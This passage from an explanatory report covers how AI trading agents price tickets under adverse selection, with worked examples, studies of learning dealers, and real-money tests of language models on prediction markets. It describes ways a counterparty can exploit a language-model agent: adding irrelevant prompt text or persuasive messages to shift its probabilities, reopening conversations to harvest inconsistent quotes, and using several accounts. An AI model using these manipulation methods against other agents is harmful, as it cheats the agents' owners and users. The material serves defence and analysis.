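Suppose the agent's belief is 0.5 and customers' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the customers know nothing, the agent would gain on average from any sale above 50 cents. But it earns most by asking 75 cents, which only a quarter of customers will pay. By the same calculation, its most profitable bid is 25 cents. The table compares the most profitable quotes with the ones that would break even.

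| Weight on the agent's own belief (λ) | Break-even bid and ask | Most profitable bid and ask | Spread needed to break even | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (customers know nothing) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0 (customers know everything) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

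Milionis and colleagues prove that the most profitable spread widens as customers become better informed, provided that extreme estimates are rare enough. In this example, the markup also shrinks, because the agent can make less profit from each customer. If every customer has perfect information, the agent does best not to trade, however the estimates are distributed.

### Two dealers that learned to overcharge

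In Glosten and Milgrom's theory, two competing dealers are enough to remove the markup. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, tested whether this happens when both dealers are simple learning programs. In their experiment, clients arrive one at a time, and each may buy a single share that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. A client values the share at its true worth plus a personal need for it, which can be negative and has a standard deviation of 5. The client buys if the lower of the two dealers' prices is below that valuation. Clients are therefore more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so the break-even price is 2.68, above the share's average value of 2.

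The dealers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible action. They had no information about the market or each other, and chose among 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9. After each client, a dealer updated its estimate for the price it had just charged, moving it 1% of the way towards the profit it had just made. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked one at random, less and less often over time. Colliard and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times, with a million clients in each run.

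In every run, the two dealers ended up favouring the same price. That price was always above the break-even level and averaged 4.97. If both charged 5.0, each made an average of 0.30 per client. Either could have made 0.59 by charging 4.9 and taking all the business, but neither learned to.

Colliard and colleagues rule out a tacit agreement to keep prices high, because the dealers couldn't see past prices and so couldn't punish each other for undercutting. They argue instead that profits were too noisy for the dealers to learn the advantage of undercutting. A dealer that undercut its rival by charging 4.9 made nothing if the client refused, 0.9 if it sold a share worth 4, and 4.9 if it sold a share worth 0, so its profits had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If its rival kept charging 5.0, a dealer would need more than 100 clients at each price before the advantage of undercutting was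 twice its standard error. But each dealer picked any given price at random only about 90 times, mostly early on, when its rival was often charging something else.

Prices fell at first because undercutting a very high price brings a large gain that is easy to detect. They stopped falling once the remaining gains were too small to detect. Learning was also harder because the rival's price kept changing. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5.0, the other learned to undercut it, although its average price took about 46,000 clients to reach 4.9.

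The dealers learned to charge more because of adverse selection. In a comparison experiment, clients were just as willing to buy, but their valuations were unrelated to the share's true worth. The dealers charged less there, but their markup over the break-even price was larger. Without adverse selection, they more often sold a share worth 0, which brought a large profit, so profits varied more and the gain from undercutting was harder to detect. Markups also grew when clients' needs varied more, even though this lowers the break-even price.

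Colliard and colleagues then tested how trained dealers react to change. For 1,000 clients, they widened the gap between the share's two possible values from 4 to 7, which makes adverse selection more costly. Within a few hundred clients, the dealers' average price rose from about 3 above the share's average value to almost 4 above it. When the gap was narrowed to 1, prices didn't move. After the gap widened, lower profits made the dealers reduce their estimate of what the current price would earn until another price looked better. After it narrowed, higher profits raised that estimate, so the dealers kept the same price.

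The dealers also overreacted to purchases. In a version with two clients for each share, the break-even price rises from about 2.8 to 3.4 after the first client buys, but the dealers raised their price from 4.8 to 5.8. They had less practice with the second client because they had to learn a separate price for each possible result with the first.

When Colliard and colleagues raised the number of dealers from two to ten, average markups fell gradually. Prices were also much closer to break-even when the dealers never stopped trying random prices. But a dealer's owner has little reason to let it experiment more, because a dealer that learns to undercut its rival gains only until the rival reacts, and then both charge less.

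The result depends on how the dealers learn. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) studies programs with no internal regret, meaning that a program would have gained almost nothing in hindsight by replacing any one of its quotes with another every time it used that quote. Under some conditions on the asset's value, the average quotes of these programs approach break-even as the gap between permitted prices shrinks.

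In Onger and Foscari's model, a trader knows the asset's value but has to trade, even at a loss. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, competing dealers bid 0.25 and ask 0.75. A trader who knows the asset is worth 0.6 buys it for 0.75, because selling for 0.25 would lose more. The break-even spread is proportional to the standard deviation of the asset's value. Two dealers that widen their spreads together may therefore be responding to greater uncertainty, without colluding or facing more informed customers.

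The dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study were programs that started with no knowledge of how their market worked. We don't know whether programs that start with some knowledge would overcharge as much. An agent trained only on its own profits could still overcharge, since it gets little evidence about prices it has stopped trying.

### Paying informed customers for what they know

The break-even formula leaves out a benefit of a narrow spread because it prices one trade at a time. What the agent learns from an informed customer may help it price the next trade. Pinter, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection*, show that competing dealers may offer well-informed customers better prices for this reason. Their model describes a private market, in which dealers know who is asking for a quote and don't see each other's trades.

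This example restates their model with tickets. An event has a 50% chance of happening, and one customer has a tip that is right 80% of the time. She asks several dealers for quotes on 50 tickets without saying whether she wants to buy or sell. After she trades with one of them, each of 100 uninformed customers asks every dealer for a quote on one ticket.

If a dealer trades with the first customer at 50 cents, it loses an average of 30 cents a ticket, or $15 in total, but it learns her tip. If she sold, the dealer lowers both its prices, which attracts buyers and leaves the unwanted sellers to its rivals. The rivals know that someone has better information, so they protect themselves with wide spreads. Those wide spreads let the better-informed dealer profit without offering very good prices. It expects to make $15 from the uninformed customers, the same amount it lost to the first customer.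 Competition for the first customer's business therefore reduces her spread to zero, and the uninformed customers pay for her information at an average of 15 cents each.

Pinter and colleagues looked for this pattern in trades of British government bonds. Better-informed clients paid about half a basis point less than others, or £50 on a £1 million trade. Dealers also traded more profitably with uninformed clients when they gave informed clients better prices. But an informed client paid more when its trades predicted later prices better than usual. The model predicts this too. Dealers still have to charge more for the trades that look most dangerous, because a client with a good reputation could otherwise pass off its best-informed trades as ordinary ones.

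An agent can use this approach only if it has other customers to trade with afterwards and its rivals can't see what it has learned. Publishing every trade removes most of the advantage.

Dealers may also benefit from informed traders they don't trade with directly. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) simulated a market with four types of learning dealer and varied the share of informed orders. In a calm market, the dealers' combined average profit was −1.18 when 1% of orders were informed and 14.92 when 90% were. In a more volatile market, profits rose less steadily, from −7.95 at 1% to 12.82 at 100%.

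In this simulation, the market price stayed close to the asset's true value when most orders were informed. When few were, the price could drift away from the true value and then reverse suddenly, leaving dealers with large losing positions. The informed traders, unlike those in Glosten and Milgrom's model, keep trading even when the price equals the true value. They are then about as likely to buy as to sell, so dealers can earn the spread from them.

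The dealers also received a small payment for each order they filled, which an agent offering its own tickets wouldn't get. Their average spreads were almost unrelated to the share of informed orders, so the higher profits didn't come from quoting narrower spreads.

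## How can a strategic counterparty exploit standing offers and repeated quotes?

The dealers described so far can change their prices after every trade, and most of their customers don't plan beyond the next one. But an agent may have promised to hold a price while news arrives, and its counterparty may make one trade only to set up another.

### A firm offer is a free option

A promise to sell at a fixed price until a deadline gives the other party a call option, because they may buy but don't have to. A promise to buy at a fixed price gives them a put option. *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) treats a dealer who posts a bid and an ask as giving an informed trader one of each. The trader pays nothing upfront for these options, so the dealer has to recover their cost through the spread.

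Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.6 and offers to sell one ticket until six o'clock. There is a 10% chance that news arrives before anyone accepts, and the news is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. After good news, someone buys the ticket before the agent can react. After bad news, nobody wants it. If no news comes first, an ordinary buyer accepts with a probability of 30%. At an ask of A, the agent breaks even when:

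0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − A) = 0.9 × 0.3 × (A − 0.6)

This gives an ask of 0.631 and, by the same reasoning, a bid of 0.569. The agent needs this spread of about six cents even if nobody knows more than the agent when it makes the offer.

| Change to the example | Break-even ask |
|---|---|
| None | 63.1 cents |
| News moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.3 | 64.7 cents |
| The ordinary buyer accepts with a probability of only 10% | 67.1 cents |
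| The chance that news comes first is 40% | 70.5 cents |
| The agent withdraws the offer in time after half of all good news | 61.7 cents |

A later deadline doesn't always require a higher ask. If news and ordinary buyers both keep arriving at steady rates, a longer offer brings proportionally more of both, and the break-even ask stays at 63.1 cents. But a single counterparty with an ordinary reason to buy will often decide within an hour, while news can arrive all day. An acceptance at 5:59 p.m. should then worry the agent more than one at 12:05 p.m. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives a related reason that thinly traded markets fail: traders hesitate to leave offers open for a long time because new public information can arrive before anyone accepts them.

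The simplest defence is to set a deadline soon after a serious buyer would have decided. If the counterparty needs longer, the agent can make its commitment conditional. It might promise to sell at 62 cents unless the weather service publishes a new forecast first, or to sell at three cents above the value implied by the latest forecast. Both sides must be able to check the condition. An offer that lapses whenever the agent changes its mind isn't firm, and a counterparty can't plan around it. The agent could also charge for the option separately. Holding a 60-cent price open costs it 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 cents, or one cent on average, so it could charge one cent upfront and then sell at 60.

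These conditions don't protect the agent from private news, or from public news that the counterparty reads first. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clients who act on slow-moving information from clients who are faster than the dealer. When a fast client accepts a price that looks bad for them, the price is probably out of date. In the paper's model, small trades with the first group can be worth making because they show where the price is heading, but with fast clients the dealer has to concentrate on protecting itself.

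An agent that hasn't promised to keep quoting can stop for a while. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) trained simulated dealers against an adversary that controlled how prices drifted and how orders arrived. Dealers that could refuse to quote, or quote only a bid or only an ask, earned higher returns or higher risk-adjusted returns than dealers that always quoted both. They didn't need to refuse often, and some still quoted 99.9% of the time. The adversary changed market conditions rather than waiting to accept a stale offer, so this is indirect evidence about firm offers.

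### Buying to move the price

An agent that revises its prices after each trade is less likely to leave a stale offer open, but a trader can move its prices on purpose. The earlier agent, for example, has a belief of 0.60 and thinks 20% of its customers know the outcome. If an uninformed trader buys a ticket at 69.2 cents, she can resell it only at the new bid of 60 cents, so she loses 9.2 cents.

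Now suppose the agent updates in the same way but trades at a single price equal to its belief. She buys a ticket at 60 cents, the price rises to 69.2 cents, and she sells the ticket back at that price. Her sale returns the price to 60 cents, so she can start again. A hundred round trips cost the agent $9.23, whether or not the event happens.

To find the spread that prevents this, suppose each purchase multiplies the agent's odds by u, and the agent sets its ask odds by multiplying its current odds by s and its bid odds by dividing them by s. If the agent's odds start at o, the trader buys at odds of o × s. The agent's odds then rise to o × u, so she can sell at odds of o × u/s. She makes a profit if o × u/s is greater than o × s, which simplifies to:

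u > s²

The break-even quotes in the example have u and s both equal to 1.5, and 1.5 is less than 1.5² = 2.25. An agent that charges break-even prices and updates by the same formula always has u equal to s, so it is safe from this trade. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps u at 1.5 but narrows its spread.

| s | Trader buys at | Trader resells at | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
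| 1 (no spread) | 60.0 cents | 69.2 cents | +9.2 cents |
| 1.1 | 62.3 cents | 67.2 cents | +4.9 cents |
| 1.225 (the square root of 1.5) | 64.8 cents | 64.8 cents | 0 |
| 1.5 (break-even quotes) | 69.2 cents | 60.0 cents | −9.2 cents |

An agent could lose money if the part of its software that sets prices and the part that updates its beliefs make different assumptions. Suppose the pricing part assumes that 10% of customers are informed, which makes s² about 1.49, while the updating part assumes 40%, which makes u about 2.33. A trader can then make 9.4 cents on every round trip. The same test applies to persuasive messages. If a message multiplies the agent's odds by more than s², a trader can buy a ticket, send the message and sell the ticket back at a profit.

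The condition also assumes that every trade is for one ticket. Suppose the agent at 0.60 will trade up to 500 tickets at its posted prices and updates by the same factor for a trade of any size. The trader buys three single tickets, at 69.2, 77.1 and 83.5 cents, which raises the bid to 77.1 cents. She then sells the agent 500 tickets at that price. If the event really has a probability of 0.60, on average she loses about 50 cents on the three purchases and makes about $86 on the sale.

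A limit of one ticket per quote stops this. If she buys three tickets and then sells three, one at a time, she loses 23.5 cents. The limit has to apply per quote rather than per customer, because a trader can open several accounts. It also makes the agent less useful to an honest customer who wants 500 tickets. The agent could instead quote a price that gets steadily worse as the order grows, in line with Easley and O'Hara's argument about trade size.

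### A market maker with a capped loss

Hanson designed an automated market maker that does this. It is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster receives a fixed sum plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes. In Hanson's version, anyone can replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the amount due under the rule for their forecast and pay the amount due for the one they replaced. Someone who raises the probability of an event from 0.60 to 0.692 gains b × ln(0.692/0.60) if it happens.

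This is the same as selling tickets at a price that rises continuously with each fraction of a ticket. To move the price from p to p′, a trader buys b × ln(new odds/old odds) tickets and pays b × ln[(1−p)/(1−p′)] in total. With b at $100, moving the price from 60 to 69.2 cents takes 40.5 tickets and costs $26.24, an average of 64.7 cents each. If nobody else trades in between, selling them all back returns exactly $26.24, because the total depends only on the starting and ending prices. A round trip therefore earns nothing, even though there is almost no spread on a tiny trade.

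The number of trades doesn't affect the market maker's total loss, because each trader settles with the one before and the market maker pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) concludes that traders as a group can take only what one person could have earned with a single report. If the price starts at 50 cents, the market maker can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 when b is $100. With the same b and a starting price of 60 cents, the maximum loss is $51.08 if the event happens and $91.63 if it doesn't.

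The cap also limits the damage from stale prices. Suppose news raises the probability of the event from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent with a firm offer to sell 500 tickets at 60 cents has an expected loss of $100. Hanson's market maker sells 98 tickets to the first person who reads the news, at an average price of about 71 cents, and has an expected loss of $9.15.

However, Hanson meant the loss as a subsidy. Someone who wants a good forecast pays traders to improve it, and b sets the most they are willing to pay. Unlike Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, the market maker doesn't try to break even by charging uninformed customers. An agent that only wants to trade without losing money would have to add a spread.

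The cap also no longer holds if the agent overrides the formula. Suppose a trader who knows that the event will happen buys until the price rises from 60 to 69.2 cents, and the agent then reruns its forecasting model and moves the price back to 60. The trader can make another $14.31 by repeating the purchase. After ten resets the agent has lost $143, well above the $51.08 cap for that outcome. The agent can safely move the price itself only if it treats each change as the start of a new market with its own possible loss.

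### Bluffing

A capped loss protects the market maker, but not the people who learn from its price. Suppose the price is 50 cents, b is $100, and a trader with no information spends $22.31 buying until the price reaches 60 cents. If a second trader takes the rise as good news and buys until the price reaches 70 cents, the first can sell for $26.57 and keep $4.26 whatever the outcome. If nobody reacts, the first trader can sell for the original $22.31. But if someone better informed pushes the price back to 50 cents first, the first trader can sell for only $18.23.

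An informed trader's profit from bluffing depends on how their information fits with other traders' information. Suppose a building will open on time only if a steel supplier and a glass supplier both deliver, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. A ticket that pays $1 if the building opens on time starts at 25 cents. One trader learns that the steel won't arrive, and another is about to learn whether the glass will.

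If the steel trader is honest and sells until the price is close to zero, the profit is about $29. If the steel trader bluffs, they spend $40.55 to push the price to 50 cents, where it would be if the steel were coming. Half the time, the glass is coming. If the glass trader believes the bluff, they then buy until the price reaches, say, 99 cents. The steel trader sells until the price is almost zero and ends up about $420 ahead. The other half of the time, the glass isn't coming, so the glass trader sells before the steel trader can, and the steel trader loses the $40.55. The bluff earns about $190 on average. When it works, the glass trader loses $391, and the market maker loses the same $29 it would have lost to an honest trader.

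Bluffing works much less well when the two traders have separate clues about the same thing. Suppose the price is 50 cents and each trader has a clue that is right four times in five, with independent errors. If the first trader's clue is unfavourable, selling until the price is 20 cents earns an average of $19. If they instead bluff by buying until the price is 80 cents, then correct it after the second trader reacts, they lose an average of $8, even if the second trader believes the bluff. The second trader's clue will probably be unfavourable too, so that trader tends to push the price down before the bluffer can resell.

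Hanson acknowledges that traders may be tempted to "strategically lie" while they exchange opinions. He argues that if a scoring rule pays them repeatedly, their behaviour should eventually settle into an equilibrium in which each can predict what the others will say next. This equilibrium is little help to an agent that has to trade before it is reached. That agent needs to consider whether the last buyer would have gained by misleading it through the price, especially if the buyer can still sell.

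### Different answers to the same question

A counterparty can profit without moving any prices if the agent's prices already allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. For example, an agent that charges 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, loses five cents on every pair it sells. An agent that keeps a single probability and adds a spread can't make this mistake, because its two asks always add up to more than $1. But a language model that answers each question from scratch may give inconsistent probabilities.

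In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for such answers by asking three models related questions about future events. These are some of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations, with the profit a counterparty could have made if the model had traded at those prices.

| Questions | Answers | Counterparty's trades | Certain profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who isn't a Democrat win? | 50% and 55% | sells both tickets | 5 cents |
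| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan directly cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will its death toll "reach four figures"? | 3% and 10% | buys the first, sells the second | 7 cents |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% | buys the first, sells the second | at least 20 cents |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35% and 88% | sells both tickets | 23 cents |

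When models answered related questions in separate conversations, they contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and question type. When they answered in one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues counted every contradiction equally, however small. Their result suggests that an agent is safer if it can see its earlier quotes. A counterparty can get around this by opening a new conversation, unless the agent keeps a record of its quotes across all conversations.

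Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much money such contradictions could cost. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling in a particular range. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A counterparty could buy tickets on the two separate ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents, making 3.3 cents on the three tickets.

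For each set of answers, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit a counterparty could make per ticket traded. It averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Two agents with similar forecasting records may therefore lose very different amounts to a counterparty who exploits their inconsistencies.

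The profit per ticket also shows how much spread the agent needs. If a counterparty can guarantee itself at most two cents per ticket, raising every ask and lowering every bid by two cents removes the guaranteed profit on those events. But honest customers also pay the wider spread, and the protection works only if the agent knows how inconsistent its quotes can be. Adding related events never reduces the possible profit and may increase it.

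A counterparty may also be able to make the answers worse by adding irrelevant text to the question. Andrews and Sarkar added notes saying, for example, that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent, and the most harmful one raised the certain profit about tenfold. Counterparties who write part of an agent's prompt can try many wordings and trade on the most profitable one, so an average over ordinary questions understates the danger to that agent.

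Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the inconsistency. An agent could therefore estimate related probabilities together, store them, and calculate every quote from the stored figures. It would also have to recognise reworded versions of earlier questions. Before accepting a trade, it could check whether the trade, combined with its existing ones, guarantees a loss.

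Training might reduce the problem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising a model during training by the largest profit a counterparty could guarantee by betting against its answers, which can be calculated without knowing which events happened. The choice of questions matters, as an earlier attempt at repair shows. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted answers did better on the rules of probability the program had used, but they did no better on other rules and weren't more accurate.

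Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit available against Hanson's market maker, which limits the loss from inconsistent prices. Suppose an agent gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. If it buys unlimited $1 tickets at those prices, it loses ten cents on every pair. If it runs a separate market maker for each question with b at $100, the certain loss is only about $1 in total, because the trades pull the two prices into line. Hanson also proposed a single market maker for all combinations of events, which would keep every price consistent. But he warned that exact calculation can become impractical with many events, and that errors in calculating the probabilities could let traders profit indefinitely.

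Prices also have to be consistent over time. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.60 and expects a report that is equally likely to be good or bad. It would move to 0.80 after a good report and 0.50 after a bad one. These average 0.65, so its current price is too low by its own estimates. A counterparty buys 100 tickets on the event for $60 and 30 tickets on a bad report for $15, where each winning ticket pays $1. After a good report, they sell the event tickets back for $80. After a bad one, they sell them back for $50 and collect $30 on the report. Either way, they spend $75 and receive $80.

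*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that the largest certain loss an agent can suffer this way on a single ticket is D/(1+D) of its wealth, where D is the gap between its current probability and the average of its later ones. In this example, that is 4.8%. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer has no such gap, because its expected belief after the next trade equals its belief now. An agent that overreacts equally to good and bad reports can also have no gap, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that an agent updates correctly.

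### What the quotes give away

Even consistent quotes can help a counterparty by revealing what the agent holds, because a risk-averse dealer lowers both its buying and selling prices when it owns too many tickets. If an agent usually buys at 50 cents and sells at 69, but today quotes 47 and 66 with no news about the event, an observer can guess that it wants to sell. A buyer might then wait for a lower price. A trader with access to another market might sell there first, pushing the price down before the agent can sell its tickets.

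Barzykin and colleagues call this price reading. They model a dealer in a currency market whose lopsided quotes, known as skew, cause the market price to move against it. The dealer's best response is to quote a wider spread even when it holds no position, because any position it takes on will be more expensive to unwind. Once it holds a position, skewing its quotes more would help it unwind sooner, but skewing them less would reveal less about the position.

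The proposed solution is for the dealer to show different prices to different clients. It skews prices more for clients who don't read its prices for information. For those who do, the right amount of skew depends on how often they trade. Frequent traders help the dealer unwind its position, so it hides only a little from them. It hides more from clients who watch its prices but rarely trade.

In 100,000 simulated runs, a dealer that ignored price reading made less money on average than it would have without readers. Hiding all skew from the readers restored the profit but greatly increased the dealer's risk, especially when the readers did much of the trading. With the recommended quotes, the dealer made more money and took less risk than when it ignored price reading. Barzykin and colleagues chose how strongly the readers reacted, so the simulations don't show how common price reading is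 or how much it costs real dealers.

An agent that can't tell its customers apart, or whose customers compare prices, can't use this solution fully, but it can still limit how many quotes it gives to people who never trade. Without a limit, someone can request a price every minute and track the agent's position for free. If they have to trade now and then to keep getting quotes, they pay the spread for that information.

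Quotes can also reveal what the agent knows. Lovo describes a model in which one dealer knows the outcome, its rivals don't, and all of them post prices at the same time. With a starting probability of 0.6 and 20% of customers informed, a dealer that knows the event will happen asks $1 and picks a random bid up to 50 cents. One that knows it won't happen bids $0 and picks a random ask above 69.2 cents. Rivals can't predict the exact price they have to beat because it is random, but they can tell the outcome once they see both prices.

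## What happens when AI agents bet and bid?

In 2026, researchers gave language models real money to trade on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on elections, prices, weather and other events. Most of the models lost money. Some of it may have gone to better-informed traders, but fees, spreads and poor forecasts also cause losses, and the experiments only partly separate these causes.

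### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) opened a $10,000 account for each of six models on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All six lost money over the 57 days from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model reviewed its account every 15 to 45 minutes and could search the web, keep notes and trade without human approval. It could trade only at prices that other traders had posted, and it could put no more than 15% of its account into one market.

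| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Share of settled bets that made money | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 31% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 52% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 29% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15% | no trades |

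The same models also traded real money on Polymarket, a blockchain-based market where they could search for their own opportunities. From 9 February to 9 March, they lost an average of 1.1% there, counting the one that never traded. The Kalshi accounts lost about 10% of their starting money between 15 February and 9 March. But the models made only 481 trades on Polymarket, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi over the full 57 days, so their smaller losses don't show that they traded better there.

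The six accounts' results are also not independent. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi bets were on the weather, so one surprising day could hurt several models at once. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% in just over five hours, when several related bets settled against it together.

### Costs, poor forecasts and better-informed sellers

Zhang and colleagues report that spreads on prediction markets are often 2 to 5 cents, so a buyer pays 1 to 2.5 cents more than the midpoint. Kalshi also charges a fee for accepting a posted price, which *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent ticket. Together, the spread and fee add 2.75 to 4.25 cents to the cost of that ticket, or 5.5% to 8.5% of its price. This added cost roughly doubles if the agent sells before the ticket settles,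 and the models in *Prediction Arena* closed 51% to 83% of their positions early.

If costs averaged 8% of each trade, Claude Opus 4.5's 886 trades would have had to average about $37 for costs alone to produce its $2,591 loss. Grok 4.1 Fast made only 129 trades, which would have had to average about $300 for costs alone to produce its $3,075 loss. Costs could plausibly explain most of Claude's loss. Grok's loss looks more like bad forecasting, since only 15% of its settled bets made money.

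One way to measure trading costs is to run a trader that picks its trades at random. Because it makes no forecasts, it should lose only the spread and the fees on average. Arora and Malpani replayed the recorded prices of four Kalshi events from January 2026 to compare such a trader with a small language model and with a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises.

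| Trader | Tickets traded | Total result | Result per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Simple price rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The language model lost over 20 times as much as the random trader but traded 25 times as many tickets, so its loss per ticket was slightly smaller. Four events are too few to conclude more than that, and the simple rule made nearly all its profit on one of them, a market on the price of Bitcoin.

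Informed traders can hurt an agent even if it only accepts other people's prices. An offer that looks cheap to the agent may still be available because better-informed traders have refused it, or because one of them posted it. Delay makes this worse. The models in *Prediction Arena* saw prices from the start of each review, which could be out of date by the time they traded. If good news had arrived in between, someone else would probably have bought the cheap tickets already and the model's order would fail, whereas after bad news the order would go through. Zhang and colleagues say orders often failed because nobody was offering tickets at the model's price, but they don't measure whether the successful orders were worse than the failed ones.

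Insiders probably contributed little to the Kalshi losses. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a study of how to detect informed trading, uses weather markets as a comparison group because inside information is unlikely there. But other traders may have had better weather models or more recent temperature readings than the agents could find with a basic web search.

One could also score the agent on markets where it chose not to trade, to separate poor forecasting from adverse selection. If it is just as inaccurate there, the problem is its forecasting. If it is much less accurate on the tickets it bought, the process that leads to a trade selects for its mistakes.

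### Betting more when the market disagrees

Raven-Agent is a program that trades on Polymarket using a language model's probabilities. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates what five staking rules would have earned from the program's past forecasts.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every ticket that looked underpriced | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
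| Stakes proportional to disagreement with the market | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on each ticket that looked underpriced by over 5 cents | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on each ticket that passed Raven's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven's own stakes on tickets that passed its checks | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

Flat and proportional staking each put a total of $580 on the same 58 tickets. Proportional staking lost five times as much because it put more money on the tickets where Raven's probabilities differed most from the market's.

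Adverse selection predicts this. Suppose an agent values two tickets at 60 cents each, and one sells for 55 cents and the other for 20. An ordinary seller might easily accept 55 cents, so perhaps only one in ten sellers at that price knows that the event won't happen. Few ordinary sellers would accept 20 cents, so perhaps four in five sellers at that price know. The tickets are then worth 54 cents and 12 cents. On average, the agent loses about 2% of its money on the first and 40% on the second, which looked like the better bargain. With equal stakes, it loses 21% overall. If it stakes eight times as much on the second ticket, in proportion to the apparent gains of 5 and 40 cents, it loses 36%.

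One of Raven's forecasts shows how such a disagreement can arise. In March 2026, a ticket that paid if crude oil did not reach $100 by the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and Raven valued it at 82. Raven started from the market's 65.4% probability that oil would reach $100. It subtracted 20 percentage points because only official closing prices counted, 17 because a note on the market's page put oil only at "70+", and 10 because little time was left. But other traders could read the same rules, page and calendar, so the market price probably reflected much of this already, and Raven counted some of the evidence twice. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest if the probability is right, would have put 72.5% of Raven's funds on this ticket. Raven's rule was to stake a quarter of that amount.

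Overconfidence could also explain the result. An overconfident agent disagrees most with the market when its own estimate is furthest off, so stakes proportional to that disagreement put the most money on its worst estimates. Raven's forecasts on these trades had an average squared error of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. However, a buyer who overrates a fairly priced ticket loses only trading costs on average, so overconfidence could cause larger losses only if the tickets were also overpriced. Informed sellers could explain the overpricing, but equally overconfident buyers could also have pushed prices too high.

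The results could also be due to chance. The interval for flat stakes includes zero. The interval for proportional stakes doesn't, but it treats the 58 trades as independent. Raven's candidates included several tickets on the price of oil in the same month, which would tend to win or lose together. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger. In an earlier set of 90 Raven trades, flat stakes made 10.9%.

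The results with Raven's checks are another reason not to blame disagreement alone. Raven's stakes also grow with disagreement, up to a limit, yet they made money on the 42 tickets that passed the checks. The 16 tickets that failed had lost 26% with flat stakes. The checks rejected trades with old price data or few other traders, where a better-informed seller is especially dangerous. But they also rejected low-confidence forecasts, so removing forecasts that were simply bad may have helped as much as avoiding better-informed sellers.

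### Auctions without fees or insiders

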